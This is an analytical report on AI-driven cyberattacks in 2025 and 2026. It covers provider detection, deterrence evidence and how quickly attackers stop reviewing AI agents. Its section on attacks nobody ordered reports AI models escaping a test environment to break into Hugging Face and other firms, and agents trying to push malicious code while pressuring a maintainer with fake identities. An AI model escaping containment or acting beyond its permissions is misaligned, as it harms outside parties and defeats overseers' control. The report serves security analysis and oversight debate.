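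A provider can respond by looking at how the parts of an attack fit together. Anthropic has expanded its automated detection to cover behaviour that distinguished the riskiest accounts it banned, such as how they organised AI agents. This works less well when the attacker splits the work between companies. GTG-15001 used Claude for conversations and other providers' models for reply suggestions and images, so no provider could see the whole operation from its own records.

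Banning an account may only briefly restore a provider's ability to see what an attacker is doing. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert research platform in May 2026, the platform's operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was working from ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic can ask users it suspects to verify who they are, but GTG-50020 had already automated its responses to identity checks on other services.

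Vehent points out that account bans don't work against attackers who run an open-weight model themselves, because they don't need a provider. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading American companies' models, and that criminals could also buy models with their safeguards removed.

### What the UK's cyber agency saw

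Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw AI-assisted attacks increase sharply between September and late November 2026. The NCSC thought attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available attack frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An AI provider would not see attacks that used open models, and might have trouble recognising those that went through resellers.

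The NCSC says the attackers used no new weaknesses, and that their agents' tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the agents tried many weaknesses in quick succession. Some attacks caused outages, and others gave the attackers a way back in that an agent or a person could use afterwards. An attack that starts without human approval may therefore still involve a person later.

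CyberScoop reported that the NCSC believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. That is encouraging because installing a security fix blocks an attack whether or not a person approved the attack. But the agency could only judge attacks it knew about, and the ones it missed may well have used subtler methods.

### When to look for the person and when for the machine

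Inside a network, defenders should mostly look for signs of the AI agent. Agents can break in within hours, and defenders can see a canary or a leaked task label while the attack is still under way. Working out who approved the attack takes longer and usually requires records that the victim doesn't have.

Knowing who runs an operation is more useful when the operation keeps coming back. An operator can replace an account, a key or a server in a day, but may keep the same employer, political cause or favourite talking points. Outside investigators who know the operators can recognise them when an automated filter can't, as All Eyes on Wagner did. The same knowledge can help governments decide whom to punish.

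AI providers have reason to look for both, because they can often see the operator's messages alongside the agent's work. An approval gate is most useful to a provider that has already found the attack, because the agent has to wait for the operator's answer. GTG-1002's operators mostly took weekends off, so an agent could have waited at a gate for up to 63 hours, from 6pm on Friday to 9am on Monday. In that time, the provider could have banned the account and warned the target. exploit_agent launched its attacks without human approval, so a provider would not have had this extra time.

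## Whether the people behind automated attacks can be deterred

Once investigators know who runs an attack, governments can punish that person and hope to deter others. Deterrence means that someone who could attack decides not to, either because they fear getting caught (deterrence by punishment) or because they expect the attack to fail or earn too little (deterrence by denial). An arrest can also end a campaign by jailing its operator, which protects later targets even if it deters nobody else.

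Punishment works only on a named person or organisation with something to lose, such as freedom, savings, a career or the ability to travel. An AI agent has none of these, so the threat of punishment has to be aimed at whoever set it up. Google has not named anyone behind exploit_agent, for example, and its operator has little to fear until someone identifies them publicly.

An operator who starts an automated attack and then leaves it alone is probably still criminally responsible under American law. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites a 1991 case in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. By the same reasoning, an operator would still be responsible if an AI agent picked the victims.

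### Certainty and severity

A simple model treats the threat of punishment as a product:

expected punishment = chance of getting caught × loss if caught

In this model, doubling prison sentences deters as much as doubling the chance of arrest. Real people seem to respond more to the chance of arrest. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviewed research on crime in general and concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. *Illegal Computer Hacking* (Young and Zhang, 2007) surveyed 127 people at a hackers' conference and found that the certainty of punishment deterred hacking but its severity did not. People who attend a conference may have more to lose than members of a ransomware group, so the result may not apply to serious criminals.

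Guitton (2012), in *Criminals and Cyber Attacks*, tested whether a better chance of identifying attackers reduces cybercrime. National figures for France, Germany and the UK from 2003 to 2010 suggested that it could, but they provided only 24 yearly observations. The British count of businesses attacked also rises by exactly 114,290 every year, so most of its values are evidently straight-line estimates.

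Guitton's second analysis, of individual cases, is more useful. It found that the risk of being identified deterred only people who understood how investigators trace attackers, acted rationally and worried about the social or economic cost of punishment. Some other hackers didn't know the risk, and others expected to be admired for their skills. New Zealand police arrested a teenager, Owen Thor Walker, as the suspected leader of a group that had swindled £12.5 million. The court fined him £5,500 and discharged him so that he could help the police. Guitton also warns that a well-informed hacker may respond to the risk by hiding better.

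Some of the best measurements of deterrence come from a milder crime, paying a website to flood somebody else's internet connection with traffic. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds and that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

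Similar warnings might deter novices who download AI attack frameworks, since they may not know how easily investigators could trace them. The warnings would probably have little effect on an experienced extortionist.

### What happened after the action against LockBit

LockBit, a ransomware group, supplied its software to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept 80% of any ransom. According to Trend Micro, LockBit was responsible for 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023. Police from several countries seized its servers in February 2024 in Operation Cronos and took further action in May.

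The police weakened LockBit but didn't persuade everyone behind it to stop. In May 2025, a database leaked from the panel that LockBit's affiliates used to manage attacks. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* analysed the leak and found that the newest version of the business was "operating in a degraded state".

The effect on ransomware as a whole is harder to judge. Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, recommend measuring this effect separately from the effect on the targeted group, because affiliates can move to a rival. A year after the operation, Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency told Computer Weekly that ransomware attacks had levelled off after rising quickly. He partly credited other police operations and greater awareness among companies, and expected attacks to increase again unless the operations continued. His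 agency had helped lead the operation, so he had some interest in its success, but his claim is fairly modest.

*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, examines 29 interventions against ransomware groups up to March 2024. It uses the groups' leak pages, where criminals name victims and threaten to publish their data. Of the 17 groups with an active page at the time of an intervention, 8 continued, 7 stopped and 2 changed their names. Those that continued usually listed fewer victims than before.

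Seven out of 17 is encouraging, but some of those seven groups might have closed anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. Police tend to choose groups whose pages have been up for a long time, which makes it less likely that the closures were a coincidence. A group could also take down its leak page and quietly keep attacking.

The study also allows a rough comparison of punishment and denial. Arrests and sanctions increase the attacker's risk. Freezing cryptocurrency or giving victims a free decryption tool reduces the reward, and seizing a leak page forces the group to rebuild it. Groups that stopped had most often lost a leak page, although 9 of the 13 experts whom Meurs and colleagues interviewed thought such seizures were mainly symbolic. Losing the page may also have frightened a group, because it showed that the police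 had found its server.

But rebuilding can be very quick. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of the 48 largest services selling traffic-flooding attacks. Vu and colleagues found that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, and the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had very little effect on attacks. This evidence fits Meurs and colleagues' recommendation to use frequent small interventions of different kinds rather than a single large one.

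### Taking the Prince Group's money

The Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, faced unusually severe financial punishment. In October 2025, American prosecutors indicted its chairman, Chen Zhi, and seized about $15 billion in bitcoin allegedly linked to him. The Record's *Feds sanction Cambodian conglomerate over cyber scams, seize $15 billion from chairman* reports that the United States also imposed sanctions on 146 associated people and entities, and that Britain seized London properties, including a £100 million office building. The U.S. Treasury Department accused the group of building and running scam compounds that relied on trafficked workers. The group denies the allegations.

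Cambodia detained Chen and sent him to China in January 2026, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. His case shows that a scam boss can lose both his money and the protection of the country where he works, but not that fewer people lost money to scams. *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group* (Young, Davies and Yan, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned another nine people and 26 companies in June, so American officials evidently thought that parts of the group's network still needed attention.

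Other syndicates don't seem to have abandoned the business. New compounds have appeared in Myanmar since autumn 2025, though their owners may have planned them before the seizure. Scam bosses who run compounds are also unusually easy to punish, because a compound needs land, buildings and thousands of workers. A studio like GTG-15001, which used Claude to run fake dating profiles, needs much less property, so a government has less to find and seize.

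The United States also issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 telling the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into or damage computers. Any case that began after the order was at most six months old by early December, too recent to measure its effect on other attackers.

### Fewer accomplices, more attacks each

A criminal group with many members is hard to keep secret. Internal chats leaked from the ransomware groups Conti in 2022 and Black Basta in 2025. Investigators can use such chats long afterwards. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* draws on material from Conti and the related group Trickbot to examine the protection that Russian state bodies allegedly gave cybercriminals.

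An operator who replaces colleagues with agents has fewer people who might leak, inform or get arrested. But each remaining person runs more attacks, and any attack could contain the mistake that identifies them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member has a 5% chance per year of exposing the group and each attack has a 0.5% chance of leading police to it. If all these risks are independent, then:

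chance of exposure = 1 − 0.95^(number of people) × 0.995^(number of attacks)

| Source of exposure | 20 people, 10 attacks | 2 people, 200 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A member | 64% | 10% |
| An attack | 5% | 63% |
| Either | 66% | 67% |

Both groups face almost the same yearly risk, but the smaller one carries out 20 times as many attacks, so its risk per attack is about one twentieth as high. Longer prison sentences are unlikely to make up the difference, since a ten-year sentence would have to become 200 years, which no one could serve. Automation can therefore weaken deterrence even when the police catch as many groups as before.

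In practice, the risks of detection aren't independent across attacks. If 200 attacks run from one server, a single mistake can expose them all. Agents also leave a written record that may replace some of what an informant would have told the police. For example, CrowdStrike recovered session histories from the operators behind the South Korean bank breaches.

Arresting one of these operators could also prevent more harm than arresting one member of a large syndicate. A single arrest might have ended the Cairn hacker's whole campaign against shopping sites. But Vu and colleagues note that arresting individuals in a large criminal market may mostly help their competitors. Anyone can download Cairn, so an arrest could stop one campaign without making the next one less likely.

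### Attackers whom courts can't reach

According to CyberScoop, investigators used to treat a sophisticated intrusion as a sign of a state attacker and a crude one as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation, because AI lets a lone hacktivist or a small criminal group run campaigns that used to require many skilled people.

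This makes deterrence harder because a government has to know whom to threaten. If it confuses criminals with foreign spies, it may impose sanctions on a state that had nothing to do with the attack, or ask a state to arrest people who were working for it.

Other clues still help identify attackers. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian espionage because its targets, its methods and an operator's use of Russian fitted earlier public reports. But such clues identify a country more easily than a person. Anthropic published only a nickname for that operator, "JackPoterz".

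Even a full name is of limited use if the suspect's government won't cooperate. Russia is unlikely to arrest its own spies, and Recorded Future calls the country's treatment of cybercriminals "controlled impunity". Sanctions can still freeze a suspect's foreign assets and restrict their travel, but Davis told Information Age that some young hackers regard sanctions as a "badge of honour" and may rarely leave their country anyway. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate sold stolen card details through a web address that imitated the French national police's name, which suggests that they did not greatly fear arrest.

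The students in GTG-10007 had careers to lose, but one was seeking an offensive hacking job, where experience of breaking into foreign networks might help.

Denial doesn't require identifying anyone, so it seems better suited to these attackers. Its weakness is that AI makes failed attempts cheap. Each of the Cairn hacker's attempts used only about $4 worth of AI. If better security had halved the success rate, each successful break-in would have cost about $100 instead of $50. That would deter only someone who expected to make less than $100 from a victim. Even if it hadn't deterred the hacker at all, better security would still have protected about half of the companies that the hacker breached.

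A spy who needs one particular ministry's files can't move to an easier victim so readily. But a state may keep trying for years, and it pays its operators whether or not an attempt works.

### When no one ordered the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes its chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He later said that the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

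California sued OpenAI in November for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, arguing that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would be a small sum for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter much more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

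A criminal case would be harder to bring. Cohen and colleagues argue that disabling safeguards on a capable model connected to outside networks could count as recklessness under the main American hacking law. But the provision they quote covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. Prosecutors would still have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the access, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks in by itself. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law too, because releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly may not be an offence.

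Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident the same month. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The worst was an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A person rejected the code. In its *Incident Report*, AISI accepted some responsibility. It had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and failed to reconsider those choices as models improved. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring.

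The only people left to deter are the developers and testers who chose the safeguards and the network connections, because nobody ordered the attacks and threatening the agents with punishment would make little sense. Both groups have money, jobs and reputations to lose. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record who approves each reduction in safeguards and why. Such a record would give investigators a name, but it could also help the company show that it hadn't been reckless.

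The chance of discovery may be low, though. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and only then did it find that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Two of the three hadn't noticed. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that state laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably didn't require OpenAI to report its breach. They add that under voluntary reporting, companies that are open about their failures attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Heavier penalties could therefore persuade a developer to test more carefully, but unless the law also made reporting compulsory, they could instead persuade it to say less about what went wrong.

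## How quickly attackers give up human review

In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who directed an AI-assisted attack throughout. In November 2026, Google described exploit_agent, which launched attacks without human approval. These reports show roughly when some attackers stopped approving break-ins, but they are poor evidence of how many have stopped.

### A series of first sightings

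The extortion case, GTG-2002, dates from the summer of 2025. In mid-September, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, whose operators left most of the work to agents but approved a few main steps.

Google has made similar statements since then. In April 2026, Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, said that attackers had not yet been widely seen running "fully agentic, mass-scale" attacks (Mitchell, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, 2026). In early September, Google had still not observed a fully autonomous end-to-end attack (eSecurity Planet, *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, 2026). About ten weeks later, it announced exploit_agent.

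Google's standard changed between these statements. In April, Joyce ruled out only widespread attacks, which left room for rare cases. The September statement required an attack to be autonomous from end to end. Google's quoted claim about exploit_agent covers only finding a flaw and breaking in. A person may have done the rest, in which case exploit_agent would not have met the September standard. One case is not enough to support the title of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

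The date of a first sighting also depends on who is looking. Anthropic, not Google, found that GTG-50020's agents were breaking in without approval by August 2026. Exploit_agent is therefore evidence that the practice had started by November, but other attackers may have stopped requiring approval months earlier.

The first reported break-in that no human approved is weak evidence of how quickly attackers are giving up review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nobody approves the break-in in 1% of AI-assisted attacks, and that this share never changes. An investigator who examines 50 attacks has a 39% chance of finding at least one unapproved break-in (1 − 0.99^50), and one who examines 300 has a 95% chance. Investigators could therefore announce a "first" because they had looked at more attacks.

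### What 832 banned accounts add

To measure how quickly attackers give up human review, researchers would have to count the same thing in the same population at least twice. Guru and colleagues come closest, with a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the first half of that year with the second.

Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done, matched it to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: how threatening the attacker seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. For example, someone who used AI to build working malware but had no known victim would score zero, although defenders would want to know about them. The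 score therefore measures how worrying the misuse is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose by a factor of 1.7, from 33.5% to 56.1%. A modest rise in the typical score could have moved many accounts past the medium cut-off.

The techniques attackers used AI for changed less. Phishing fell by 8.6% and developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists the user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, so attackers were apparently not using it for a wider range of jobs, but slightly more of those jobs were inside victims' systems.

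Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. They included only accounts with enough detail to identify techniques, which could also have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators got better at recording what happened inside victims' networks, later accounts would look riskier even if attackers had not changed.

The study doesn't measure autonomy. MITRE ATT&CK classifies what an attacker did but not who decided to do it, so stealing a password counts the same whether an operator typed the command or an agent chose it. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which can work as an agent, but the choice of tool made no difference to the risk scores. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used AI to move from one computer to another inside a network, which is one of the steps that GTG-1002's operators wanted to approve. Most of the other account holders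 had not had to decide whether an agent could take that step alone.

### What models can do without a person

Tests of AI models give a clearer rate, though they measure the models' ability rather than attackers' behavior. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

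In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference is large over a year:

growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

If the length of the tasks doubles every 8 months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year; if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

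Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which followed in April 2026, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a weakly defended network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never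 succeeded.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents that were given only a goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and nobody approved or corrected anything during it. In 2025, GTG-1002's operators had to catch passwords that their model had made up. The newer models evidently handled their own mistakes well enough to finish without that help.

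The range was easier than a real company in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there was no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Twelve successes out of twelve also don't rule out frequent failure, because a model that failed one run in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. Failures matter more in real attacks than in tests, because a spy whose run fails could lose access to a ministry.

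Models did worse on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither completed any of the "elite" challenges. That is rapid progress, but an attacker should still expect GPT-6 Astra to fail most medium and hard challenges of this kind.

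### Why attackers don't adopt AI as fast as it improves

AI's abilities grew quickly through the spring and summer of 2026, but officials took longer to see a matching change in attacks. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Six weeks later, the head of Britain's NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not seen the number of flaws attackers exploited rise in step with the number discovered (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). On 24 November, Martin reported that the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

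The November statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks could have multiplied from a low level, or replaced attacks that people would otherwise have run by hand, without much effect on the total. Exploitation seems to have been rising already on at least one measure. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of 8 per month in 2025, but that count includes attacks that didn't involve AI.

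Access explains some of the delay. Developers put safeguards on their strongest models, so many criminals have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the wait at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Price is unlikely to hold criminals back. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027.

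However, attackers can stop approving break-ins without using the strongest models. GTG-50020 stopped while using models less capable than Anthropic's best. An agent that fails on most websites can still be useful to someone who attacks a thousand of them, so the date a model passes a hard test doesn't predict when attackers will stop supervising it.

### When review costs more than it saves

A simple rule helps to explain who gives up review first. An attacker drops it when:

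chance of an error × cost of the error < cost of reviewing

The harm from an error means the harm to the attacker. Harm to the victim counts only if it in turn harms the attacker, for example by bringing in the police.

Suppose a criminal uses agents to attack small websites. The numbers in this example and the next are invented. The agents make a mistake at 20% of the sites, and each mistake wastes $5 of AI use, so skipping review costs an average of 0.2 × $5 = $1 per site. A five-minute review by someone paid $20 an hour costs $1.67. The criminal therefore saves 67 cents per site by skipping review, or $670 over 1,000 sites.

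Suppose a spy's AI agent is already inside a foreign ministry's network, and its next step has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm and losing access worth $500,000 to the spy's employer. Skipping review costs an average of 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000, while half an hour of a specialist's time at $100 an hour costs $50. The spy therefore keeps reviewing, even though this agent makes far fewer mistakes than the criminal's.

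Review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. That threshold is about 33% for the criminal ($1.67 ÷ $5) and 0.01% for the spy ($50 ÷ $500,000). The criminal could have stopped reviewing when agents still failed at almost a third of the sites, whereas the spy needs an agent that goes wrong only once in 10,000 steps.

AISI's doubling times give a very rough idea of how long the spy might wait. If errors occur at a steady rate throughout a task, a model's chance of an error on a fixed task roughly halves each time the length of task it can handle doubles. Getting from 2% to 0.01% takes between seven and eight halvings, which is about three years at 4.7 months each, or five years at 8 months each. The wait would be shorter if models kept improving as fast as they did in April 2026.

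The rule assumes that review catches every error. A spy who skims a summary for two minutes may miss most of them, which makes review less valuable. Delay is another drawback, especially for thieves using stolen credentials that the victim could cancel at any moment. Anthropic found that in one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker went from one developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If the attacker had waited until morning for approval, they might have lost the opportunity.

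Attackers may also care less than they used to about hitting the wrong victim. Joyce told Mitchell's publication that criminals used to say in underground forums that they would leave hospitals alone, and that Google no longer sees them say this. An attacker who doesn't mind hitting a hospital has one less reason to review the list of targets.

### How well the rule fits the known cases

The rule predicts that attackers will give up human review sooner in attacks that take few resources and can be repeated than in attacks on a few high-value targets. Of the six intrusions in the table, three fit this prediction well, one fits partly and two fit poorly.

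| Case | What was at stake for the attacker | Human review | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn hacker | Over 1,200 online shops, about $4 per attempt | None after the start | Good |
| exploit_agent | Any website that had not installed a fix | None before the break-in | Good |
| GTG-1002 | About 30 companies and government agencies | Approval at a few main steps | Good |
| GTG-20006 | Access to ministries and drone makers | Close in intrusions, none for some copying and phishing | Partial |
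| GTG-50020 | AI companies and an unreleased model | None before some break-ins | Poor |
| Land-records thief in Japan | A server with its default password | A person led the attack | Poor |

GTG-20006 fits the pattern better when its tasks are considered separately. Its agents could rebuild and test malware repeatedly before using it, so mistakes mattered very little. Copying files from a victim's cloud storage was riskier, because an unusual download could alert the victim and end an intrusion that had taken weeks. The group still left the copying to scheduled jobs. Perhaps these were simple enough that errors were very rare, but Anthropic has published no error rate for them.

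GTG-50020 is harder to explain. Its operator was after something very valuable and had demanded at least $1.5 million over another victim's data, so a few minutes of review would have been little effort by comparison. The operator could try the same attack on about 30 companies, so any one failure mattered less. But a failed attempt might also have warned the other companies, and the operator apparently accepted that risk.

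The theft of Japanese land records departed from the rule in the opposite direction. The target was easy to enter, but a person led the attack and used AI mainly to plan and build tools. Setting up an agent framework also takes time, which the rule leaves out. Someone who attacks only a few organisations may spend more time automating the work than the automation saves.

Outside hacking, operators also kept people more involved where they had more to lose. GTG-15001 let software handle small payments, while romance-baiting syndicates reserved human specialists for the largest transfers. The Bangladeshi producer of fake news barely checked its stories. The Iranian opposition group behind GTG-84006 had a reputation to protect and formally reviewed its output.

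The cases that fit the rule support it only weakly, because once an attacker's behavior is known, it is easy to explain it by assuming that mistakes mattered a lot or a little to them. The cases may also be a biased sample. Much of the evidence of break-ins that no human approved comes from attackers who left their servers exposed, and people who attack thousands of low-value targets may be more careless about this than spies are. A spy who had stopped reviewing an agent's work would therefore probably be missing from the table.

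### Which decisions are going fastest

The list below ranks decisions by how quickly attackers seem to be giving them up, fastest first. Each confidence rating applies to the decision's place in the ranking. Nobody has measured the share of attacks in which people still make each decision.

| Rank | Decision | How fast it is going | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checking that a password or break-in works | Very fast | High |
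| 2 | Approving break-ins at cheap targets | Fast | Medium |
| 3 | Choosing individual victims | Fast in mass attacks, slowly in espionage | Medium |
| 4 | Approving steps inside a prized network | Slowly | Low |
| 5 | Appearing live to a victim | Slowly | Low |
| 6 | Judging and using what was stolen | Slowly | Medium |
| 7 | Setting the overall goal | Hardly at all | High |

Attackers give up checking results first because it is very easy to automate. GTG-50020's agents routinely checked results less than a year after GTG-1002's operators were questioning their model's results. An agent that checks its own work also makes fewer errors, so by the rule above attackers have less reason to keep human approval. They may therefore give up both decisions in quick succession.

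Attackers had already partly automated the choice of individual victims before AI agents existed. Opportunistic hackers have long scanned the internet for vulnerable systems and attacked whatever they found, so some of the cases in which software picked the victims continue an older practice. AI has made this practice more useful to attackers by helping them understand the unfamiliar systems they find.

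The order of ranks 4 to 6 could easily be wrong. GTG-1002 is the clearest evidence of people approving actions inside prized networks, but it dates from 2025, and the models that solved Zero Energy needed less human involvement. Attackers may hand live calls over to AI sooner than the table suggests, because criminals already use face-swapping and would only need to automate the conversation too. An agent could follow standing instructions about which stolen material an employer or buyer wants, but a person still has to decide what to do with the most valuable finds.

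Setting the goal is the last decision attackers give up, because they gain so little by handing it to an agent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face had no human goal behind it, but it isn't evidence that attackers are giving up this decision, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen to let an agent pick a target.
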